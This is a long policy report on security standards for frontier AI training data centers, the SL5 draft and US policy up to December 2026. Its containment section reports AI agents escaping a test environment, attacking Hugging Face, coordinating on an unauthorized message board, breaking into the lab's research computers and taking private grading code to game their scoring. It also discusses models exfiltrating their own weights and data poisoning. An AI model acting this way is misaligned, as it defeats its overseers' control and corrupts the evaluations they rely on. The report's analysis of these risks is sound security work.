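The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compares the most widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well in the settings they were written for, which do not include AI training.

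Most existing standards assume that attacks cross the edge of a network, where a firewall can inspect the traffic. But in a training cluster, an enormous amount of traffic runs between the chips inside, and ordinary monitoring tools may not be able to keep up with it. The cluster also regularly saves checkpoints, which are portable copies of the partly trained model that let engineers resume after a breakdown. The existing standards do not protect these checkpoints well enough. Outside classified settings, they rarely require adequate shielding against stray signals. They also lack a common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a training run, which makes it harder to write a response plan. Labs therefore have to treat a training site like any other data center or invent their own rules.

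The foundation recommends adding an overlay, a set of extra requirements for AI, to a proven standard. Thiergart and colleagues do this with SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, which many high-security organizations already use. Many of the controls have blanks for an organization to fill in. For example, one limits unescorted access to people with an authorization the organization chooses, and the draft fills this blank with the highest of five private clearance levels.

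Version 0.1 adds guidance to 43 controls in 10 families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. It is far from complete, since a full standard would also include most of the controls in existing high-security rules, such as the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold classified information. NIST (2026) put the draft on the agenda of its July workshop, along with a RAND standard for the less demanding SL3.

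### How it differs from a SCIF

Under the draft, a lab's most sensitive work would move to a network with no outside connections. It could cover several sites, including offices in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) argued for keeping city offices because getting frontier engineers to move to the desert would be extremely hard, since none of them want to go.

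Any room with access to the network would be a "Red Zone", built to an applicable subset of the SCIF rules, with controlled double-door entrances and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Within the network, "weight enclaves" would hold the covered models and the systems that need direct access to their weights. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, but elsewhere on the network they could test new code quickly in confined environments, without the full review. Many everyday experiments would therefore not be subject to the strictest rules.

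Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, but their design would let code enter and model outputs leave through controlled connections, which does not meet the official CNSS definition of an air gap.

The draft is stricter than the SCIF rules in one respect. Those rules require protected cabling, such as hardened and alarmed conduit, only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone.

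Inspection is much weaker than it is for SCIFs. The heads of intelligence agencies accredit SCIFs, but under the draft a company's own chief security officer or site manager would approve its buildings, and their employer loses time if a building fails. The draft lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. Outside inspectors would be an obvious improvement, although they would need vetting too.

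The staffing rules may also be hard to apply. The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, the highest for custodians of the weights. Only people at that level could enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Every workstation on the network is in a Red Zone, so an ordinary researcher could work there only with a custodian as an escort. A lab would have to clear most of its researchers at the top level, which would make that level less selective, or use many of its most trusted people as escorts. Thiergart said in her talk that the extreme compartmentalization typical of government programs would reduce the industry's productivity too much, so this rule seems likely to change.

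### Why it starts with buildings, chips and staff

The first version concentrates on measures that take years to implement. A lab can change a password policy in a week, but a chipmaker has to build security features into a chip before sending the design to the factory.

The SL5 standard calls for AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the server around them. The chip would decrypt incoming data internally, stop the server from reading the chip's memory, and run only signed code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not fully meet these requirements. Their memory protection depends on the server's main processor, and commercial chipmakers do not design this protection to withstand physical attacks. Labs therefore have to press for better features while the next chips are still being designed. It is not known whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

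Buildings pose the retrofit problem that Gladstone AI described. Vetting staff takes time because a company must first set up a program, find people to run it and work out what employment law allows. It would then have to rescreen its top-level staff every 13 months.

The Task Force's schedule may be too slow. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. That is at least a year before the Task Force's target. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before labs reach SL5.

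### What companies need from the state

Thiergart agreed with RAND that SL5 would need government help, and said in her 2025 talk that the lower levels would not. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal published by IFP, the RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, spells out much of what the government would contribute.

| Need | What a company can do | What the state could add |
|---|---|---|
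| Vetting | Use a detailed questionnaire, lawfully available records and interviews | Government investigations, and exceptions to employment law |
| Threat intelligence | Monitor its own systems and share warnings with other companies | Regular and emergency reports from intelligence agencies, and clearances to read them |
| Testing | Hire commercial experts to attack its defenses | Quarterly attacks by the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA |
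| Encryption between sites | Run two commercial encryptors from different suppliers in series | NSA-certified equipment, available to agencies and their contractors |
| Hardware | Inspect samples and put security features in contracts | Government anti-tamper technology and access to trusted chip suppliers |

Vetting is the largest gap. The draft's questionnaire is modeled on the SF-86, the application form for a government clearance, but a company can check the answers only against sources open to private employers. State privacy laws may also limit how closely it can monitor staff in California, where many frontier researchers work. Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private version of a clearance program but doubt that it is enough.

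Like Gladstone AI, Thiergart considers the government's clearance process too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. Nevo wants federal agencies to design a faster screening process for the industry and cites Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules as a precedent. Private companies run most American nuclear plants under those rules, so the state can set strict vetting requirements without employing the people it vets.

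Testing is easier to arrange. Nevo proposes test attacks that use break-ins, deception and software flaws unknown to the manufacturer, as a foreign intelligence service would. Some would start with a real employee's login, to see how much a disloyal insider could take. Commercial testers cannot fully imitate a foreign intelligence service, but the agencies could run such attacks against a private lab without taking it over.

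Nevo's proposal for the facilities goes further than the Task Force's. The government would begin with a feasibility study and then fund small pilot sites that run finished models. These sites could also house a model in an emergency, if it proved after training to be too important to leave where it was. Full-scale sites would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them through partnerships, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

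Nevo's case for public money rests on the market failure that IFP described. For example, if China planted a back door in an American model for use in a war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. This is a good argument for subsidies or binding rules but a weaker one for government ownership, since the state could pay for secure buildings that companies own.

Since 2024 RAND has become more optimistic about running finished models at SL5, but its 2024 doubts still apply to training. The SL5 sites it proposed in August 2026 would use one-way links and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND recommends the sites for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects.

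### Training spread over several sites

The SL5 question that matters most for how labs build is whether training across several sites could comply. Companies may want to split a training run because no single site has enough power. Usually, each site holds a copy of the model, and the sites constantly exchange updates to keep the copies identical.

The draft makes this very difficult. Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, and enclaves at different facilities cannot connect directly over a network. For any transfer above the outgoing data limit, staff would have to carry the data on encrypted drives.

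An update contains roughly one number for every number in the model, so if a model takes up one terabyte, a full update might too. Sending it in a day requires a link of about 93 megabits per second, and a thief who controlled that link could take the whole model in a day. Compressing the updates a hundredfold would allow a link one hundredth as fast, and the theft would then take 100 days. The data limit protects the weights only while everything that legitimately leaves the enclave is much smaller than the model.

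Thiergart and colleagues suggest a way around this, which they call speculative. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Different sites could generate attempts separately and exchange updates once a day on physical drives. Nobody has shown that this would work well enough for a frontier model.

The SL5 standard also leaves open whether a state could break into long-distance links protected by two encryptors. If not, the rule might be relaxed. If the rule stands, companies would have to put each large run on one enormous campus, which would be harder to supply with power and easier to sabotage.

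Isolation also does not solve the problem of poisoned data. Training material from outside can contain hidden patterns that later make a model misbehave, and an air gap does not block material that staff bring in deliberately. The draft requires automated screening, with human review of suspicious items, but acknowledges that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

### Whether any lab has committed to SL5

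No frontier lab appears to have publicly committed to SL5 by December 2026. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to a specific security benchmark for models with comparable risks. An estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

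Anthropic has explained why it will not make such a promise alone. When it announced a new version of its safety policy in February, Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's judgment on SL5 as an example of how hard the highest requirements would be for one company to meet. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company reasons that it might fall behind if it kept some commitments that others did not match, which would be bad for safety. This is the same problem as in the example of two companies that both skip security.

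Even in its recommendation for the industry, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls only for security roughly in line with SL4 once AI can automate research, the stage for which the Task Force designed SL5. RAND did not design SL4 to stop a leading state's top-priority operations, and a model that can do AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation.

In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototype environments to measure how much air-gapped work would reduce productivity. It has not published the result in its roadmap, and it had done little on the matching physical security. It planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments "in the near future", and had started to introduce other controls from the project into its normal operations.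 The roadmap's goals are not binding.

In November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He called this a very substantial delay, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So at least one company is willing to give up some of its lead for security without a government order. Six weeks is still much shorter than the years that new chips and buildings would take.

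## US policy from the AI Action Plan to December 2026

Federal policy left the companies' preparations for SL5 voluntary. Between July 2025 and December 2026, the Trump administration called for high-security facilities for the government's own AI and offered security help to AI companies that wanted it. None of its main public policies required companies to isolate their frontier training.

### The AI Action Plan

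The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of recommended actions for federal agencies, on July 23, 2025. One heading reads "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage", which does not cover the commercial data centers where companies train frontier models.

Agencies would probably use AI with some of the government's most sensitive data, so the data centers "where these models are deployed" had to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", according to the copy of the plan in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). RAND's SL5 is meant to withstand much the same attacker. The administration's concern here was government data and the finished models that agencies would use to process it, whereas Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI wanted to stop China from stealing models that companies were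 still training.

Under this heading, the administration recommended that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST work with industry to write new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. It also recommended that agencies make more use of classified computing. The standards could eventually help commercial labs, which can apply standards written for military data centers to their own.

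The administration addressed the labs' own security in a different part of the plan, with a single recommendation that agencies work with leading developers to help them protect their innovations from hackers, insider threats and other risks. The recommendation did not specify what kind of attacker the labs should be able to withstand, and it did not include air gaps or clearances.

The AI Action Plan's infrastructure chapter calls for energy and telecommunications systems free of hardware and software from foreign adversaries, which addresses one of the Harris brothers' concerns. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration encouraged companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, but left the choice to the developer. A government can promote open models and still want the strongest ones kept secure, but the plan does not specify which models should be open and which should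 be secured.

### NIST's draft and workshop

NIST's main contribution so far is Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, published a year after the plan. The draft describes the plan's high-security data centers as places for training models as well as running them, a broader reading than the plan's heading suggests. But NIST guidance applies to national security systems only if the officials in charge of them approve it, and private companies are free to ignore it. The draft therefore does not bind the military and intelligence data centers in the plan's heading or the commercial ones that train frontier models.

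Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, list the threats and suggest solutions. They do not set a minimum level of security. They leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related project, and so leave most questions about classified-grade isolation to later work.

The draft mentions physical air gaps only in passing, as something a data center sometimes needs to keep its training data clean and legally compliant. Guo and Tomlinson put more weight on "zero trust", an approach that assumes attackers will get in and makes every user, device and program keep proving its identity. Zero trust is far easier for a company to adopt than an air gap because it doesn't require disconnecting anything. The draft lists state-sponsored spies among the threats, but it presents limits on how fast data can leave,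 one of the stronger defenses against such spies, as an option for some high-security sites.

Guo and Tomlinson are also more relaxed than the SL5 Task Force about training across several sites. Microsoft already links separate data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables to train models across them. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept the traffic between such sites, but they do not propose banning these links.

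Supporters of stricter isolation have at least been able to present their ideas. An ODNI official gave opening remarks at the July workshop, and the agenda from NIST (2026) lists a talk on "AI705" by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force. AI705 adapts ICD 705, the intelligence community's SCIF directive, to the work areas of frontier AI data centers. Another session covered physical and personnel security. NIST has not committed to any of these ideas.

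NIST guidance often becomes compulsory later. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), gives the example of SP 800-53, which federal procurement rules require contractors to follow. The SL5 draft builds on that catalog of controls. Procurement is probably the most realistic way for the new guidance to bind frontier labs, since several of them sell to the government. But a contract usually covers only the systems that serve the customer, so a company might have to secure the data center that runs the military's copy of a model but not the one where the model was trained.

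### The defense and intelligence authorization acts

Congress has also addressed AI security through procurement. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. The framework must address insider threats, tampering and theft, with the strictest security for the systems that foreign hackers most want. The framework applies to AI companies only as contractors, and Congress did not specify an air gap or security clearances for the people who train commercial models.

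The same law includes the year's intelligence authorization act, whose Section 6601 requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign actors. The guidance is aimed at state attackers, but companies do not have to follow it.

The idea of a government facility got no further than a House bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, introduced in June 2025. The bill would only have had the NSA describe what a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment would involve. The USCC had called for a national AGI project, but Section 1535 of the defense act likewise only set up a Defense Department committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

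The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 was still before Congress in early December 2026. The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026) that lawmakers were considering adding tighter chip export controls to the bill.

### The national security memorandum of June 2026

President Trump came closest to the proposals in a memorandum he signed on June 5, 2026. That memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for supplying national security agencies with enough advanced computing. The roadmap should include "advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements", if Congress provides the money.

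The facilities are mainly for running finished models. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes their purpose as "to run future AI systems at scale". The memorandum lets agencies develop their own AI when commercial products do not meet their security or mission needs, so the government could conceivably train models there. That would not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to move their own training there.

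For the labs, Trump gave defense, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their most advanced AI. The help could include:

- intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which experts attack a company's AI systems
- assistance with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and cyber protection for data centers
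- technical support like that given to defense contractors

This closely matches what Thiergart and Nevo think companies need from the state. It also goes well beyond Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which mainly promised developers information and has been replaced by Trump's. If agencies carry it out properly, companies could get government help with vetting, the largest gap in the SL5 draft, without becoming part of a government project.

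The weakness is that companies can decline help, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* makes clear. A lab loses nothing by accepting a free intelligence briefing, but it has a competitive reason to refuse vetting that slows hiring. Companies that accept help do not have to reach any particular security level.

An air gap around the training site would not have stopped some of the theft that worried the administration. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train an imitation. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House accused China of doing this to American models on an "industrial" scale. The imitator uses the same connection as paying customers, so to stop distillation a company would have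 to detect the questions or restrict who can use the model.

Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum. It might contain stricter measures than the public text.

### Voluntary review of new models

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with models that are unusually good at hacking. The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump added that this part of the order did not authorize compulsory licensing.

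The order's rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk apply only to the government's access to the model, not to the lab that built it. A spy could also have stolen the weights during training, weeks or months before any official saw the model.

Officials had 60 days to design the review framework with the companies. On August 3 the White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that the order classifies the hacking test and the threshold but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

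The companies that met officials at the White House the next day agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as quoted in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). A month later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

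Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework sets any requirements for the labs' own security. It probably does not require isolation, since the order limits it to classifying models, giving the government access and choosing trusted partners. There is a reasonable case for keeping the threshold secret, because publishing it might show foreign governments what the NSA can measure. The case for keeping the general terms secret seems weaker, especially when small companies may have to decide whether to take part.

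The government had already shown that it could compel AI companies to act. In June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, which effectively took them off the market. Forlini reports that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available, but does not say what changed. Officials might be able to use the same power to demand protection against spies, and a company that could not sell its best model would have a strong reason to agree. The threat would be weaker for models that companies keep for their own research, which the SL5 Task Force most wants to protect.

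### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Their commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

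On December 3 the White House gave the companies until December 31 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors will presumably check.

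These commitments do not include an air gap, a clearance requirement or a promise to withstand a foreign intelligence service. But outside auditors could later provide the independent inspection that the SL5 draft lacks, if the January standards cover espionage. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding, which would make the wording of those standards much more important.

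### Containment as a second reason for isolation

Most of the proposals focused on keeping spies out. In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI gave labs a stronger reason to worry about containing AI models.

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment meant to isolate them. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

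Five agents also got into OpenAI's own research computers on July 19, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026). They built on other agents' work to run commands there, change the test's settings and retrieve private grading code. Forlini reports that Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its models.

A real air gap would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents would have had no connection to it. It would not have protected OpenAI's research computers if they had been on the same isolated network. A lab also needs barriers inside the network, so that an agent in one test cannot reach anything else.

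Clearances and guards also do little about a model that is already inside and has permission to run code. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among a data center's "insiders", but an employer cannot check a model's finances or threaten it with prison. Limits on outgoing data are more useful because they would slow down both a spy trying to steal the weights and a model trying to copy its own weights out of the building.

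The evidence for this danger is better than much of the public evidence on espionage at the labs, because OpenAI itself confirmed the break-in. But it supports a smaller change, since a company can disconnect its tests and training runs from the internet without moving its researchers into a SCIF or involving the government. OpenAI has since disconnected the training of its most advanced models.

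Federal policy did not change much in response. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) discussed the August talks in the context of several incidents in which models seemed to go rogue. But Trump had ordered the review framework in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. A government review shortly before release would also be too late to contain a model during earlier tests.

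### The NSA's request on cryptography

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA, according to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

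The companies replied on December 5 in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

A small team working with an intelligence agency on closely held results resembles a compartment in a classified program. But the reported request was much narrower than the proposals. It concerned one field of research, allowed the companies to refuse, and did not involve moving any training to a secure site. It also did not cover the methods for building better models that Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect.

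Restricting the findings may not be enough. If a model can find such weaknesses, anyone who steals it could use it to find them again, so keeping the findings secret would also require protecting the model's weights. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, secrecy can only provide time to repair the affected systems, and the people repairing them will need to know at least some of the findings.

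### Proposals and policy compared

"Adopted" in this table means that the government made something its policy, whether or not anyone has built it.

| Element of the proposals | Status | Public policy by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-security facilities for running AI on government work | Adopted | A goal of the AI Action Plan and the June memorandum, dependent on funding |
| Federal land and faster permits for data centers | Adopted | Offered without the security conditions of Executive Order 14141 |
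| A technical standard for high-security AI data centers | Partly adopted | A voluntary NIST draft that leaves buildings and staff for later |
| Threat intelligence and test attacks by government experts | Partly adopted | Offered to willing companies |
| Government vetting of lab staff | Partly adopted | Help for willing companies, with no clearance requirement |
| A supply chain free of adversaries' equipment | Partly adopted | A goal of the AI Action Plan |
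| Binding security rules for AI companies | Partly adopted | Section 1513 covers AI that the Defense Department buys |
| Compartments for sensitive research | Partly adopted | The NSA asked for one in cryptography; the labs restricted access to their findings |
| Air-gapped frontier training | Not adopted | No public requirement |
| Commercial training sites that can withstand top state attackers | Not adopted | The AI Action Plan sets this goal for military and intelligence data centers |
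| A national AGI project | Not adopted | A Defense Department committee studies advanced AI |

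## Classified AI computing that has been built

Some of the secure facilities the government wants for running AI on its own work already exist. A nuclear weapons laboratory runs an OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer, and two new Amazon-based cloud services handle secret work. Others are still planned. As far as the public record shows, none of them trains frontier models.

| Facility | Who runs it | Accreditation | Published size | Status |
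|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado supercomputer | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Classified network | 2,560 AI superchips | Running OpenAI's o3 since 2025 |
| Secret-level cloud for defense contractors | Amazon | Secret | None | Opened in June 2026 |
| Nuclear weapons cloud | National Nuclear Security Administration, with Amazon | Secret, including nuclear weapons data | None | Launched in June 2026 |
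| AI cloud for intelligence and defense agencies | CoreWeave and Leidos | Data centers accredited as SCIFs | None | Announced in July 2026 |
| Expansion of Amazon's government clouds | Amazon | Unclassified to Top Secret | Nearly 1.3 gigawatts | Construction due to begin in 2026 |

### An OpenAI model at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists there would share it with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

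That May, OpenAI staff accompanied by armed security brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. By late August, the laboratory had moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and was running o3 there for work such as studying how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Scientists use it from their desktop computers much as other people use a chatbot. The laboratory's head of high-performance computing told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it".

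OpenAI had trained o3 before the model reached Los Alamos. The laboratory has records from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, which Vox calls training data for AI, so its scientists may well be adapting models or building small ones. Either would fall far short of developing a new frontier model.

The classified network at Los Alamos protects the laboratory's weapons data, but it did little to protect o3's weights. OpenAI was still serving the same model to customers from less protected commercial data centers, where a spy could try to steal the weights instead.

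Venado had been doing unclassified science, and isolating it cut off several research projects. Vox gives this as a big reason Los Alamos planned to introduce two new supercomputers in summer 2026, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work. An AI company that isolated its best cluster would likewise need other machines for any work that had to stay connected.

### Amazon, CoreWeave and the nuclear security agency

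Private companies have run classified data centers for years. In 2014, Amazon opened what it calls the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work, and by 2017 the company was accredited at every classification level.

Amazon's new Secret-level service is for defense contractors, which previously had to build and maintain their own classified computer rooms. They can now rent space in Amazon's and connect to it over private lines from their secure buildings. Amazon says setting up a new classified environment takes days instead of months. The service has a provisional authorization from DISA, the military's network agency, and its first user was Northrop Grumman, which makes aircraft and missiles.

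A frontier lab could not rent the same service to train its next commercial model, because the service is open only to organizations in the government's industrial security program, and only for classified work. It also operates at the Secret level, which is lower than the Top Secret/SCI protection that RAND uses as its benchmark for SL5. Still, the service lets organizations work at a classified standard without building their own facilities, and a similar service would help smaller developers if the government opened one to them.

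The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, launched its own cloud with Amazon in June 2026. NNSA (2026) describes it as the first cloud authorized across the agency for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that includes nuclear weapons designs. It connects distant laboratories and factories and gives them shared tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also run some AI work, but training frontier models is not among its stated purposes.

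CoreWeave and Leidos's plan comes closer to what advocates of isolation want. CoreWeave rents AI chips to leading labs, and Leidos is a large defense contractor. CoreWeave intends to put its cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers, where intelligence and defense agencies could train models as well as adapt and run them (CoreWeave, 2026). Leidos would handle the security architecture and help with accreditation. The companies have given no size or opening date, and say the amount of computing will depend partly on what Congress funds.

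Constantin (2026) writes in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the main constraint is clearance rather than chips. This is probably true of the work the agencies have in mind. An agency that wants a model to find missile launchers in satellite photographs needs far less computing than OpenAI needs to train its next flagship model. For frontier training, chips and electricity would also be serious constraints.

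Amazon has announced the largest plan, an investment of up to $50 billion that would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for government customers. They could use it to train their own models or to run finished ones such as Anthropic's Claude. In November 2026 AWS, Amazon's cloud division, was inviting agencies and national laboratories to learn how to reserve "pods" of this computing. This suggests Amazon had started selling the capacity, but it may not have finished building any of it.

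### The gap in scale

The research group Epoch AI measures a data center's computing power by the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match it. Each of Venado's 2,560 superchips contains one processor of the H100's generation, so Venado is equivalent to roughly 2,600 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts this at about 7 percent of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 therefore has the computing power of roughly 1.2 million H100s, or about 450 Venados.

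The gap has grown since the briefcases arrived. In June 2025, the largest AI data center had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, or 117 Venados. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. To match the frontier, a government would have to keep expanding a classified training site at roughly that pace, but agencies usually buy a supercomputer every few years.

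Amazon's expansion is the only classified project with a published size close to that of the largest AI data centers. New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, was the largest by power in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site's computing equipment can draw 1,037 megawatts. Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts for the government would exceed that, but Amazon will divide it among Top Secret, Secret and unclassified regions and many customers, so a single training run would probably get only a fraction of it.

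Amazon has built data centers at frontier scale and has run air-gapped clouds, but it has not announced an air-gapped site at that scale. The main obstacle may be that no customer is willing to pay for one.

### The Genesis Mission and Argonne

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The White House compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The congressional commission had called for a program to build AGI, but the Genesis Mission is meant to speed up science, with the goal of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. Vox puts the initiative at $320 million, less than 1 percent of what Amazon may spend on its government clouds.

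The Energy Department relies heavily on companies to supply the rest. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) explains that companies contribute computing and other resources in the hope of future business, instead of winning ordinary contracts. Google, for example, offered $40 million in AI use and cloud credits. This gives scientists cheap access to good models, but it gives the department little power to demand expensive security from those companies.

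The mission's most ambitious facility would be at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build and use a center with computing on the scale of 100,000 AI chips. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reports that Nvidia had agreed to be an anchor partner. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. Replies were due on August 21, so Argonne was still finding out who might fund the project.

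If each chip did the work of four H100s, a figure chosen for illustration, the Argonne center would have about a third of the computing power of Colossus 2, enough for serious training runs. But Argonne wants it for science, engineering and medicine, with outside partners among the users, which would be hard to combine with an air gap and security clearances. Any security terms would presumably come later, in agreements with the companies that build and finance the center.

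### The Ohio campus

The Ohio project is the only one of these with frontier training as a stated purpose. In March 2026 the Energy Department announced a 10-gigawatt data center at the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, one of the 16 federal sites it had named the year before. CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants* reports that the plan included up to 10 gigawatts of new generation, mostly from natural gas. The developer is SB Energy, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank.

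Anthropic, Microsoft and Google also approached the Commerce Secretary about the site, according to Smith, but OpenAI got it. On August 17 OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease for about 8 gigawatts, nearly eight times the current capacity of New Carlisle. OpenAI said it needed the space for frontier training and growing demand for its products. SB Energy will build, own and run the data center. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028, and construction should continue through 2032.

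The campus will cover both private land and land the Energy Department controls, so calling it a federal facility would be misleading. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, reports that SB Energy's permit applications placed several data centers on just over 1,000 acres of private land, and that it was unclear whether OpenAI's first buildings would be on the federal site. The old plant has needed years of cleanup for radioactive contamination.

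The location affects how much security the government could require. Conditions in a federal lease might not apply to buildings on private land next door. The government's control of the electricity from the new gas plants will not help much at first either, because the first 800 megawatts will come largely from the existing grid.

No security terms for the campus are public. OpenAI's announcement covers jobs, water, electricity bills and free software credits for students, but not protection against espionage. OpenAI and Nvidia also plan to publish a technical paper on what they learn there about running large clusters reliably. That is normal for a commercial project but would be odd for a site built to keep its methods from China. The Energy Department may have asked for unannounced protections in its lease.

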